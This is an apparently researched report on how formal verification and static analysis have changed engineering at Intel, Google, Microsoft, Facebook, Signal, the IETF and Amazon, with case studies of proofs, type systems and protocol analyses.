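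Engineers normally simulate a new processor before it is built. They list the situations they consider interesting and run random inputs until they have covered as many as they can. This finds many bugs, but an operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, far too many to test. Simulation is also slow. A simulated Core i7 ran at two or three cycles a second, while the real chip ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation Intel could do on a large group of servers equalled no more than a few minutes of running one real processor.

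Intel's proofs used symbolic simulation, in which the inputs are variables instead of particular values. For a circuit that adds two bits, *a* and *b*, ordinary simulation needs four runs to cover every case. A symbolic simulator needs one, and it returns a formula for each output. The sum bit is 1 if exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1, and the carry bit is 1 if both are. The tool then compares these formulas with the specification. Engineers could check most microinstructions this way, but they had to split harder ones, such as multiplication and division, into several stages.

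The cluster also contains control logic that decides which operations happen when. To check it, the engineers wrote an invariant with about 800 parts. The invariant was so large partly because the chip switches off clock signals to unused circuits to save power, and the proof had to account for this.

Intel had used proof alongside simulation for about ten years, and this had worked well for earlier execution clusters. During the Core i7's development, managers therefore decided to wind down separate simulation work on the chip's execution cluster. Engineers dropped the random testing that aimed for full coverage, but still used simulation for early checks and some stress tests, and as a temporary substitute where proofs were late. The proof work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working on it at any one time, roughly the size of a normal testing team or slightly larger.

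Three bugs in the cluster survived until Intel had made the first chips, fewer than in any other cluster. This is encouraging, though the clusters do different jobs and some may have been harder to get right. Simulation of the whole chip caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five bugs to incorrect specifications and two to proofs that the team had not finished in time. In one case, as with MongoDB's endless loop, the design and the specification contained the same mistake, which came from an earlier project.

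The team also turned the proofs' assumptions about the rest of the processor into automatic checks and ran them during simulations of the whole chip. Many of the assumptions needed correction. The proofs therefore still depended on simulation, even though it was no longer the main way to check the cluster.

Kaivola and colleagues argue that replacing simulation a little at a time is hard. Engineers simulate a list of situations and hope that the runs will also reach some they forgot to include. If they prove that one feature works and stop exercising it, they may lose those accidental discoveries. They therefore have to keep running most of the same simulations, and the proof saves little work. If they instead add proof to a full simulation programme, simulation finds most of the bugs first, so the proof seems to bring little benefit for the effort.

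Airbus could replace tests more gradually because each unit test concerned one function with its own requirements. Once a proof covered a function, Airbus could drop that function's unit tests without weakening the tests of neighbouring functions.

According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), comprehensive proof of execution clusters had become standard in virtually all Intel Core projects. After researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, security flaws that let programs read data they should not access, engineers adapted the existing proofs to search the clusters for possible data leaks.

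## What did type systems and automatic code analysis change?

Airbus's engineers write a contract for every function they prove, and Intel's had to specify thousands of microinstructions. Programmers who use type systems and automatic analysers have to specify much less, because the tools' builders decide in advance which errors to look for. Almost every program should avoid using memory it has already freed, for example, so programmers don't need to write that requirement for each one. This convenience has made such tools the most widely used source of partial guarantees.

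### How Rust prevents memory errors

In C and C++, programmers mostly decide for themselves when to free memory. If a program frees memory and later uses an old pointer to read it, it may read data that another part of the program has since stored there. Attackers can sometimes exploit this error, called use after free, to take over the program. Another common error is a data race, in which two threads access the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one of them changes it.

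Rust is a programming language for the same kind of low-level work as C++. Its compiler excludes both errors with rules about ownership and borrowing. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but no reference may outlive the value. At any moment, a value can have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it.

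```rust
let record = String::from("balance: 50");
let view = &record;        // borrow the record
drop(record);              // error: the last line still needs view
println!("{}", view);
```

Here `drop` would free the record while `view` still refers to it, so the compiler rejects the program. It would accept the same lines with the last two swapped. The rules also catch this data race:

```rust
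let mut count = 0;
thread::scope(|s| {
    s.spawn(|| count += 1);
    s.spawn(|| count += 1);    // error: a second reference that can change count
});
```

If the compiler allowed two threads to add 1 to a shared counter without a lock, both might read 0 and write 1, and the program would lose one of the two additions. The programmer can fix the code by putting the counter inside a lock that admits one thread at a time.

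The compiler cannot check everything an operating system has to do, such as controlling hardware or calling functions written in C. Programmers put this code in blocks marked `unsafe`, where they can use raw pointers, which the borrowing rules do not cover. The compiler still checks ordinary references inside these blocks, but a mistake with a raw pointer can corrupt memory anywhere in the program. Rust's guarantee therefore holds only if every unsafe block is correct. It also does not cover whether a program does what it is meant to do, so a two-copy store written in Rust could still acknowledge a write too early.

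### Why Google left old Android code alone

Around 2019, Google's Android team began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code, including Java, Kotlin and Rust, which Google introduced as a direct alternative to C and C++. The team left most of the existing C and C++ in place. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) explains why this approach could reduce vulnerabilities quickly even though most of Android's code would remain memory-unsafe for years.

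The argument is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. If a vulnerability survives for 2.5 years on average, and the chance of finding it stays constant, the fraction left after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/2.5). After five years this is *e*⁻², or about 14%, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Google obtained this factor from Android and Chromium, the project behind its web browser. A study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which give a factor of 3.4.

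Suppose programmers add 100 memory errors to a system every year. The total will settle at about 250, since each error lasts 2.5 years on average. If they start writing 90% of new code in a safe language, they will add only 10 errors a year. The total will fall to about 55 after five years and eventually to 25, even though the amount of unsafe code is still growing. Google's simulation, in which the switch takes ten years and the code doubles every six years, also shows a large fall.

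Both lifetime estimates are based on vulnerabilities that have been found. If old code contains many undiscovered ones, it is less safe than the calculation suggests.

Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024).

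Rust cannot explain much of the early decline, because Android's developers added very little of it before 2023. Java and Kotlin may have contributed, and Google also credits parallel work to make its C and C++ safer.

The decision to change languages meets this report's test. Google gives memory safety as its reason and says it considered it inadequate to fix vulnerabilities as they appeared, make them harder to exploit, or search for them with automatic tests. The argument about age probably had more influence on what Google did with old code, since Google first published its observations about age in 2021, two years after the new policy began. Google has since concluded that rewriting old code brings diminishing returns, and has instead put money into making Rust work smoothly with existing C++.

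### How much of the difference is due to Rust?

By 2025, Android's developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++, so Google could compare the two.

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | 0.2, against about 1,000 in the past for C and C++ |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | About four times less frequent |
| Revisions before a change of similar size is accepted | About 20% fewer |
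| Time in code review | About 25% less |

A rollback is an emergency reversal of a change that turned out to have a bug.

The vulnerability rate for Rust is based on one case in about five million lines, a buffer overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF that Google fixed before release. If such errors occur at random, one case is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.1 per million lines. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its errors. If errors last 2.5 years on average before being found, only a third would be found in the first year. Allowing for both problems raises the rate to about 3 per million lines, still around 300 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

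Some of the remaining gap could be due to better tools and habits, since the C and C++ figure is historical, or to teams keeping the most error-prone tasks in C++. Still, the compiler rejects most programs with these errors, which is a clear reason to expect a very large difference.

The evidence on rollbacks and reviews is weaker. Google compared changes of similar size and counted only those by Android's own developers, many of whom use both languages, but the tasks could still differ. A change to a ten-year-old C++ component may be more likely to break something than a change to a new Rust component, for reasons unrelated to the language. Experience also matters, and Vander Stoep suggests that the team's growing expertise explains why Rust reviews became much faster between 2023 and 2024. Google could have separated these effects from the effect of the language by randomly assigning similar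 tasks to C++ or Rust, but it used changes from its developers' ordinary work.

The figures are more informative about unsafe blocks, which contain about 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines. If this code were as error-prone as C and C++, it would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, and people should have found dozens by now. They have found only one, which Vander Stoep suggests is partly because reviewers pay extra attention to unsafe blocks.

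Google has kept other protections. In the CrabbyAVIF case, Android's memory allocator had placed inaccessible areas around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have crashed the program instead of silently corrupting data. But memory safety has also let engineers remove a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage a compromised program can do). Google reports that Chromium's QR code generator, now written in Rust, runs without one and is 20 times faster as a result.

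### How many bugs would types have caught?

In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr investigated how many existing JavaScript bugs a type system would have caught, which Google's comparison cannot show. JavaScript lets programmers use any kind of value almost anywhere. For example, a function that adds its two inputs will turn 3 and "0" into the text "30". Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow let programmers declare that both inputs must be numbers, and then report the mistake before the program runs.

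Gao and colleagues took a random sample of 400 fixed bugs from 398 public projects. For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix and added type declarations around the lines the fix changed. They then ran both type checkers to see whether each one reported the bug. They initially allowed ten minutes per bug, and later spent longer on 18 that they could not settle in that time.

Each checker detected 60 bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval: 11.5% to 18.5%). They found mostly the same bugs, 63 in total. TypeScript's results depended heavily on a new option that requires programmers to say where a value may be missing. With this option, it caught 22 bugs that the previous version could not, an increase of 58%.

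The study probably underestimates what types can do, because it includes only bugs that programmers had already shared with others, and a type checker also catches mistakes while the programmer is still writing the code. On the other hand, Gao and colleagues knew where each bug was and how it was fixed, which made it easier to choose a declaration that would reveal it. They tried to avoid this bias by adding only declarations that would also suit the corrected program. Three of them independently judged the same 80 bugs, and all three agreed on about 86% of them.

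Most of the bugs that both checkers missed came from code that used values of the correct type but had faulty logic. Types could reveal some of these bugs only if programmers used them to express more of the specification. TypeScript and Flow also let programmers mark a value as `any`, which turns off most checks on it, so they give a much weaker guarantee than Rust.

An engineering manager at Microsoft told the researchers that a change which cut bugs entering the code by 10% or more would be "a no-brainer" unless it did something like double development time. The comment suggests that 15% is enough to matter, but it is a reaction to the study, not a record of a decision.

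### SLAM and the rules for Windows drivers

Some rules apply to every program that uses a particular interface, so specialists can write them once for thousands of programmers. Microsoft took this approach with device drivers, which connect Windows to hardware. Driver bugs caused 85% of Windows XP system crashes, according to *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006). One source of these bugs was the complicated rules for calling the Windows kernel.

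One rule is that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation. Microsoft's SLAM tool could check it on code like this:

```c
if (x > 0) acquire(lock);
/* work that does not change x */
if (x > 0) release(lock);
```

SLAM first makes a simplified version of the program that records only whether the driver holds the lock. This version ignores *x* and lets each `if` go either way, so it can skip the first line and then release a lock it never acquired. SLAM checks whether the real program could do the same, and would report a bug if it could. It could not, since *x* would have to be both at most 0 and greater than 0. SLAM then adds a yes/no variable for "*x* > 0" and tries again. The new version never breaks the rule, and since it allows every run of the real program, the real program never does either.

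This cycle of simplifying and refining can go on forever, but *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) reports that SLAM gave a definite answer in over 96% of checks on large classes of drivers. SLAM did not cover interactions between threads, and it relied on handwritten descriptions of how Windows responds to the driver.

Microsoft packaged SLAM and its rules as Static Driver Verifier. A senior manager said that it took a PhD to write the rules, but the team developed guidelines that let other engineers and even summer interns do it. Formal verification specialists wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in the 2009 version.

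The tool also influenced a new driver interface that Microsoft was designing. When the designers could not express a rule naturally in SLAM's language, they tried to change the interface to make it easier to verify.

During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft's own drivers had to go through Static Driver Verifier. Although engineers applied it after all their other tools, it found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, and Microsoft fixed them all. Of the defects it reported, 90% were real for the older type of driver and 98% for the newer type. Ball, Levin and Rajamani had no reliable figures for drivers by other companies.

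Microsoft later made static analysis part of its certification of drivers for Windows Server, using Static Driver Verifier, a simpler tool called Code Analysis, or both. It has since replaced Static Driver Verifier with CodeQL, which treats code as a database and searches it for suspicious patterns. The change gave up some formal strength for a tool that was easier to maintain and extend. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* explains that CodeQL works on more kinds of driver project, makes new checks easier to write and already has a dedicated team at GitHub, but could not yet match all of the old tool's checks. An empty CodeQL result also provides less assurance than a completed SLAM check, because it shows only that the search found no match.

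The certification requirement now also covers software such as antivirus and anti-cheat drivers (Eze, 2025, *Announcing Updated Static Analysis Requirement for Windows Driver Certification*). Microsoft's *Run CodeQL Analysis on Windows Driver Code* divides the required checks into two groups. A driver that fails a "must-fix" check cannot be certified. For the other "must-run" checks, companies only have to submit the results, because some of the alarms may be false.

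### Why Facebook's engineers ignored a useful tool

Facebook's Infer analyses mobile apps and server software for errors such as following a null pointer, which can crash a program. It summarises each function briefly, for example as "may return null", and uses the summary wherever other code calls that function. Infer therefore does not have to reanalyse the whole program when a programmer changes one function.

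*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that Infer at first ran overnight on the whole Android app. The team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the alarms were false.

The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review, usually within about 15 minutes. Developers began fixing over 70% of the issues it reported, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms hadn't changed. O'Hearn's slides for *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* date this "stark lesson" to 2014.

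Facebook's developers said that an alarm from the overnight list interrupted their current work and they had to remind themselves how the other code worked, whereas during review they were already thinking about the code. They also said it was hard to find the right person for an old issue, because the person who caused it might have left the company. A comment on a new change usually reached the person responsible.

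Timing may not explain the whole difference. During review, Infer reported only issues that the change had introduced, while the overnight list included problems in code already in use, some of which developers may have reasonably judged harmless. Even so, the difference is too large to attribute to the small size of the first trial, and it changed how Facebook deployed its tools. By 2019, developers had fixed over 100,000 issues Infer reported, mostly during code review.

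Long lists of alarms can still be useful to people whose job is to read them. Facebook's Zoncolan, which tracks untrusted data through the company's web code, shows all its alarms to security engineers but sends developers only the more reliable ones. In six months it prevented 211 severe problems during code review and found another 122 in existing code.

### Why Infer's makers accepted unsound results

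In early 2016, researchers at Facebook began building a tool to prove that programs had no data races, and they expected the first version to take about two years. Later that year, engineers preparing to run part of the Android app's News Feed on several threads asked for help. The engineers had to adapt hundreds of classes written for a single thread and could not wait for a proof tool.

Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) explain in *RacerD* how the team changed its goal. The Android engineers wanted fast reports of races worth fixing, including races across several classes. They did not want to annotate which lock protected which data, because they had thousands of lines to convert. Rust's compiler can exclude data races partly because programmers supply this kind of information in their types, but the News Feed was written in Java.

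The result was RacerD, a part of Infer. It summarises what each method reads and writes, which locks it holds and whether it runs on the app's main thread. It then compares pairs of methods. If one changes a field while holding a lock and another reads the same field from a different thread without the lock, RacerD reports a race. It does not explore different orders of events, because even two threads with 40 instructions each can interleave in about 10²³ ways.

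RacerD can miss a race when two parts of a program use different names for the same object. The team tried two ways to make it miss fewer races: tracking objects that escape from the method that created them, and detecting different names for the same object. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) reports that both raised too many false alarms to go into production. Astrée could give Airbus soundness with few false alarms because it specialises in one style of control software, but Facebook's code was much more varied.

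In the year to March 2018, developers fixed over 2,500 races that RacerD had reported. Benjamin Jaeger, an Android engineer, said that "without Infer, multithreading in News Feed would not have been tenable". This is good evidence that the tool allowed a riskier design, even though it could not guarantee the absence of races. People reported only three production races that RacerD had missed, all because of mistakes in the tool that the team then corrected. However, races are hard to reproduce, so others may have gone unnoticed.

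Gorogiannis and colleagues then looked for a different guarantee that would explain why RacerD's reports were so useful. A sound analysis warns about every real error. They proved instead that every warning from an idealised version of RacerD is a real race. The proof assumes that a program can take either branch of every `if` and that no function calls itself. The first assumption suited most of Facebook's Android code, where programmers rarely used `if` conditions to decide which thread could access which data.

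The theorem does not hold for RacerD itself. A modified version that is closer to the theory produced 10–57% fewer reports in tests, and Gorogiannis and colleagues did not think this alone justified replacing a tool that worked well. But RacerD's developers began to use the theorem as a guide. For example, they decided that if only one thread can reach an object, RacerD should assume the same about everything inside it. This assumption can hide real races, but it is usually true and avoids false alarms.

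## What did formal analysis change in security protocols, access policies and virtual machines?

Facebook could tolerate a few missed races because nobody was trying to trigger them. Attackers look for the rare sequences of events that testers overlook, so the code that protects other people's data has to work in every case. This code is often small, and engineers can usually state precisely what it must prevent. Formal analysis has influenced the design of security protocols, the rules that control access to cloud data, and the software that separates customers' virtual machines.

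### How tools search for attacks

A security protocol defines the messages that two parties exchange, for example to agree on a secret key or confirm each other's identity. Analysts usually assume that an attacker controls the network and can read, block, change, replay or invent any message. Many of their tools work symbolically. As Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026), in *Automated formal analysis of Signal’s Double Ratchet*, explain, a symbolic tool treats messages as expressions and ignores their individual bits. The only rule for encryption might be

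decrypt(encrypt(*m*, *k*), *k*) = *m*.

The tool assumes that an attacker without the key *k* learns nothing about *m* from the encrypted message, not even its length. Real encryption is not this perfect, but the assumption keeps the analysis focused on flaws in the protocol's logic.

Tamarin, a widely used symbolic tool, works backwards from a successful attack. Suppose a client encrypts a random number *n* with a key *k* that it shares with a server, and sends the result. To check that *n* stays secret, Tamarin starts from a state in which the attacker knows *n*. Only the encrypted message contains *n*, so the attacker must have used *k* to decrypt it. If no step reveals *k*, this is impossible, so *n* is secret. If the design model also lets attackers steal keys, Tamarin returns the theft and the decryption as an attack. The analyst can then check the weaker claim that *n* stays secret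 unless an attacker steals *k*.

ProVerif, another symbolic tool, turns the protocol into rules of the form "an attacker who knows these things can learn that one" and combines them until it finds nothing new. It approximates how often each step can happen, so it sometimes reports impossible attacks. Both tools can cover an unlimited number of simultaneous conversations, unlike a model checker that examines two or three, but a search may never finish unless an expert guides it.

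### Changing TLS 1.3 before its release

TLS protects most connections on the web. Up to version 1.2, its working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) mainly waited for researchers to publish attacks and then repaired the protocol. Attacks became much more frequent after 2011. When the group started drafting TLS 1.3 in 2014, it invited researchers to analyse the protocol before its release. *It Takes a Village* (2025) counts 28 drafts, so the group had many opportunities to act on the researchers' findings.

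Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, used Tamarin to prove the main security properties of draft 10. They then added a feature that the working group was planning, which let a server ask for a client's certificate after the connection had started. Tamarin found that an attacker could now impersonate a client:

1. Alice connects to a server run by the attacker, Charlie, who also connects to Bob's server. Each connection creates a secret key for resuming it later.
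2. Alice resumes her connection. Charlie copies her random number into a request to resume his own connection with Bob, and passes Bob's random number back to her.
3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires a certificate. Bob asks for proof of identity, and Charlie forwards the request to Alice.
4. Alice signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of the opening messages of her connection. Charlie forwards her signature to Bob, who accepts him as Alice.

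The trick worked because the hash left out the "Finished" messages, the only ones that differed between the two connections. Draft 11 included them in the hash, so Alice's signature would no longer match Bob's connection.

Someone had already suggested including these messages, and the working group might have done so anyway, but it did not know that this was strictly necessary. Cremers and colleagues report that the group updated the draft because of their findings, and the old and new drafts show what changed, so this meets the report's test.

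Drafts of TLS 1.3 changed so quickly that an analysis could be out of date within months. By draft 21, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues had to build a largely new model. *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* reports that this took about three months, mostly spent breaking the proofs into pieces that Tamarin could handle. Repeating all the proofs then took about a week, and a single proof could use more than 100 GB of memory. The team also published a copy of the draft with notes beside each passage showing what the model covered and left out.

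This second analysis confirmed most of the properties it examined, but it also showed that a client might wrongly believe the server has accepted its certificate. A server can ask for a client's certificate, reject it and continue the connection without telling the client. If the server stores data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log, a mistaken client might send sensitive data that ends up in the log. The working group decided not to fix this in TLS 1.3, so applications that need confirmation have to arrange it themselves.

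The group has since made formal analysis part of its procedure for extending TLS. IETF's *TLS FATT* describes a standing triage team of experts that assigns one member to each proposal and advises the group on its decisions. Sardar (2026), in *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*, reports that one proposal went through with a small change and no formal analysis. For another, formal analysis revealed vulnerabilities, and the IETF set up a separate working group to deal with the problem. Sardar, who carries out such analyses, also complains that members doing this work cannot contact the triage team directly, and that few people have the necessary skills.

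*Formal Methods for Security*, by Chlipala, Stefan and colleagues, reports that all major browsers use code built with formal tools in parts of their TLS software.

### Signal brings the analysis into its own development

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. In 2023 Signal published PQXDH, a new method for starting a conversation. It is meant to protect messages that someone records today and tries to decrypt years later with a quantum computer. PQXDH adds a key-encapsulation mechanism, or KEM, to the older Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The recipient publishes a KEM public key, and the sender uses it to produce a random secret and a ciphertext. Only the recipient can recover the secret from the ciphertext.

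Within a month, a team that included a Signal developer had analysed PQXDH with ProVerif and CryptoVerif. Instead of assuming that encryption is perfect, CryptoVerif uses the more precise assumptions that cryptographers use. *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2023) describes several gaps in the specification, and Signal published a second version in response.

| Gap in the first version | Possible result | Change in the second version |
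|---|---|---|
| KEM keys and Diffie-Hellman keys might have the same format | A dishonest server swaps one for the other, making part of the shared secret easy to guess | The formats must be different |
| The KEM secret might not depend on the recipient's public key | An attacker who steals one KEM private key can also compromise conversations that use the recipient's other keys | The encrypted message must be tied to the public key if the KEM does not already do this |
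| One-time and reusable KEM keys look the same | The sender does not know how soon the recipient will delete the private key | Clients should be able to tell them apart |

The first gap could have made PQXDH weaker than the protocol it replaced, because a server could have used the new KEM keys to undermine the old key exchange.

Signal's app was safe from the first two attacks because its two kinds of key had different lengths and labels, and its KEM, Kyber, already tied the secret to the public key. The changes mainly protect other companies that implement PQXDH, and Signal if it switches to another KEM.

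Signal used formal analysis from the start for its next protocol. A ratchet regularly replaces the keys in a conversation, so someone who steals the current keys cannot read older messages and soon loses access to new ones. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) reports that Signal implemented around a dozen candidates for a quantum-resistant ratchet and modelled them in ProVerif. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) reports that Signal's own engineers revised the models.

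Every time a developer submits a change to the ratchet's Rust code, a tool translates the code into F*, a language for writing proofs. If the proofs fail, the build fails. Developers can usually fix the failure by stating a missing condition or returning an error when a value is out of range. This is a clear example of formal work blocking faulty changes, and it has not stopped developers from changing the code.

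Connell and Schmidt do not identify any candidate that ProVerif ruled out, so its influence on the final design is harder to judge. Signal used simulations to settle at least one important question. Preparing several new secrets at once would have replaced keys faster but exposed more messages if someone broke into a phone, so Signal chose to prepare them one at a time.

The proofs also cover only part of the code. Signal's *SPQR* lists two results, that the ratchet code never crashes through a Rust "panic" and that its finite-field arithmetic is correct. The project's repository, *SparsePostQuantumRatchet*, records a change that removed some "admitted" parts of the proofs, which are steps assumed without proof.

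### Three attacks that earlier analyses missed

Researchers had studied Signal's older Double Ratchet for years, but Cheval and colleagues were the first to analyse all its features with an automatic tool. They found three ways to weaken the protection of past messages.

One flaw was in the Signal specification's sample code, which uses the Python value `None` for a key that does not exist yet. If an attacker sends `None` as their own key in the first message, it matches the stored value, so the code skips the step that creates a real key. The code then derives the message key from `None`, which anyone can do. ProVerif found this attack automatically because the researchers had copied the specification closely. They knew of no app with the flaw, and Signal corrected the specification in November 2025.

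The other two attacks worked on Signal's actual code. The researchers found them by inspecting the code by hand, after using ProVerif to identify which situations were dangerous. In one attack, the attacker replays the message that opens a conversation. Signal rejected a repeated opening message if it contained the same temporary key, but an attacker could alter that key without changing the secret it produced. The recipient would then have two conversations with the same secret. Anyone who later broke into the recipient's device might be able to use the duplicate to decrypt old messages.

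Bhargavan and colleagues stated in 2023 that their PQXDH proofs did not cover replays. Cheval and colleagues later examined how PQXDH and the ratchet worked together and found two flaws, one involving the replays that those proofs had left out. Signal fixed the replay flaw in less than a week, and the other about a week after the researchers proposed a repair. The attacks required unusual conditions, including a later break-in, but the fixes are strong evidence that the analysis changed the code. The analysis took several months of expert work.

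### Zelkova checks what an access policy allows

Amazon's customers write policies to control who can use their files and other resources. A correctly formed policy can still give strangers access to private data. Testing a few requests does not rule this out, because the number of possible users and file names is practically unlimited. Amazon's Zelkova tool translates the whole policy into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

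For example, a company wants only its employees to read its reports. An administrator writes this policy, shown here in simplified form:

```
Allow  everyone   to read  reports/*
Deny   outsiders  to read  reports/*.pdf
```

The star stands for any text, and a denial overrides a permission. Let *e* mean that the person is an employee, *r* that the file name matches `reports/*`, and *d* that it matches `reports/*.pdf`. For read requests, the policy *P* and the company's intention *Q* are:

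*P* = *r* ∧ ¬(¬*e* ∧ *d*)

*Q* = *r* ∧ *e*

The solver checks whether the policy allows more than the company intended by looking for a request that satisfies *P* ∧ ¬*Q*. It might return an outsider's request to read `reports/sales.csv`, a case the administrator missed by assuming that every report was a PDF.

If the administrator changes the second line to cover `reports/*`, *d* becomes the same as *r*. Then *P* requires the person to be an employee and ¬*Q* requires them not to be, so no request satisfies both. The new policy allows nothing that the company did not intend, whatever the file is called.

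Few customers would write *Q* themselves, so Amazon built Zelkova into features with ready-made questions, such as whether a policy makes data public. If a customer turns on S3's Block Public Access, S3 rejects any policy that would make files public. IAM Access Analyzer reports which resources people outside a customer's organisation can reach. As with Microsoft's driver rules, specialists write these questions once for everyone. Amazon reported in 2022 that Zelkova's use had grown in five years from a thousand solver queries a day to a billion a day.

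These features make formal results part of routine decisions. For example, S3 can reject a customer's policy based on a formal result. But Zelkova does not check that S3 enforces policies correctly, and it cannot determine whether an employee with access needs it.

### Cedar leaves features out

Amazon designed Cedar, a newer policy language, with this kind of analysis in mind. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a particular kind of user on a particular kind of resource, sometimes under extra conditions. Programmers can include Cedar policies in their own applications.

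Cedar has no loops, and programmers cannot define functions that call themselves. For matching text, it offers simple wildcards instead of regular expressions, a more flexible notation for describing patterns. As a result, evaluating a policy always finishes in a limited number of steps, and tools can translate policies into formulas that a solver can handle. Some rules are harder to express in Cedar than in an ordinary programming language. For instance, a programmer cannot write a loop that applies a custom test to each item in a list, and may have to run that test in the application before requesting a decision from Cedar.

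Amazon also needed to know that Cedar's software followed the rules of the language. Brooker and Desai explain that the team built a version in Dafny, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their code, and proved several security properties. One basic rule is that Cedar must deny a request if any policy forbids it, even if other policies permit it. The production version is in Rust. A differential testing tool compares it with the Dafny version by running both on generated policies and requests and reporting any difference.

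Nobody had proved ShardStore's reference models correct, and they turned out to contain mistakes. Cedar's proofs reduce the risk of such mistakes, but they do not cover the Rust code, which could still contain a bug that none of the generated test cases triggers.

Cedar's developers reported in 2024 that they had found and fixed four bugs while trying to prove properties of the validator, which checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them. Differential testing and property-based testing exposed 21 more in various parts of Cedar, though the tests relied partly on the proved version for correct answers. The developers later moved that version from Dafny to Lean, a proof assistant. Amazon has published the proved version and the test procedures along with Cedar, so outsiders can check this work, which they can't do for many of the company's other examples.

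### What Kani proved about Firecracker

Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on the same physical computer. Amazon's Firecracker starts small virtual machines for services such as Lambda and gives each one simulated devices, including a disk and a network card. A virtual machine sends requests to these devices through a queue in its own memory. Firecracker has to read this queue safely even if a malicious customer has filled it with misleading addresses and lengths.

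The Firecracker team used Kani, a model checker for Rust, to check this code. An engineer writes a small test program but leaves some values unspecified, such as the contents of the queue. Kani turns the code and the desired property into a formula and uses a solver to check every possible value at once. In this respect it resembles Intel's symbolic simulation.

Kani is a bounded model checker, so it follows loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. Engineers may also have to limit the size of the memory or queue to keep the calculation manageable. Brooker and Desai write that the proofs hold "no matter what the guest attempts to do", where the guest is the customer's virtual machine. That is true for the properties the team checked, within those limits. The proofs do not cover all of Firecracker, or the Linux kernel and hardware beneath it.

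The team reported in 2023 that Kani had found a bug in the queue code. A virtual machine could crash Firecracker by placing part of its queue in memory reserved for communicating with devices. Kani also found five bugs in the code that limits how much disk and network capacity each customer can use. The most significant was a rounding error that let customers exceed their limit by up to 0.01% in some cases. Ordinary tests of the limiting code had been unreliable because it depends on the clock. The team fixed the bugs and kept the Kani checks alongside its tests.

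### A hypervisor component designed for proof

A hypervisor is software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. Amazon's main cloud-computing service, EC2, uses a hypervisor called Nitro. For its Graviton5 processors, Amazon moved the part of Nitro that keeps customers apart into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* explains that all access to a virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices goes through this component. The rest of the hypervisor can use only a small set of commands and cannot reach customers' data directly.

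Engineers planned the component for verification "from the first line of code", according to the 2025 announcement *Nitro Isolation Engine*. They wrote it in a restricted version of Rust. They deliberately excluded features such as dynamic dispatch, which lets a program choose at run time which code to execute, according to an Amazon article quoted by alex.shkotin (2026) in *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. Leaving these out made the language easier to reason about in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that the seL4 team had used.

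The proofs show that the commands they cover match their specifications, never cause a runtime error, and do not let anyone read or change a virtual machine's private data without permission. The 2025 announcement put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines, and slides by AWS (2026) list 330,000 lines of proof.

Amazon chose a small component and a restricted language, which is good evidence that it restructured the software for checking. It had other motives besides proof, since Saidi notes that a smaller program is also easier for people to review and has less room for bugs. Amazon used proof alongside testing, which Saidi calls essential.

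InfoQ (2026) cites a report that Graviton5 is the first processor to bring formally verified hypervisor isolation to a major public cloud. When Amazon released the isolation component to customers in June 2026, the proofs covered only the commands for starting, running and shutting down virtual machines, and they assumed that the Rust compiler and the hardware were correct. Saidi says Amazon will extend the proofs to the other major parts that affect security and plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

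## Why have systems with formal guarantees still failed?

The Nitro Isolation Engine's proofs have limits, as all proofs about software do. Other systems have failed because of code, tools, behaviour or hardware that their proofs did not cover. In most of these cases, the proved result was still true.

### Code around the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs of their code. IronFleet uses the Paxos protocol to keep several servers in agreement, and Verdi uses Raft. Chapar is a data store with a weaker guarantee, that users never see an effect before its cause.

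The researchers found 16 bugs in a search that took more than eight months. They read the code and specifications, and looked for assumptions that might be false. They then tested the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, left disk writes half-finished and returned unexpected errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

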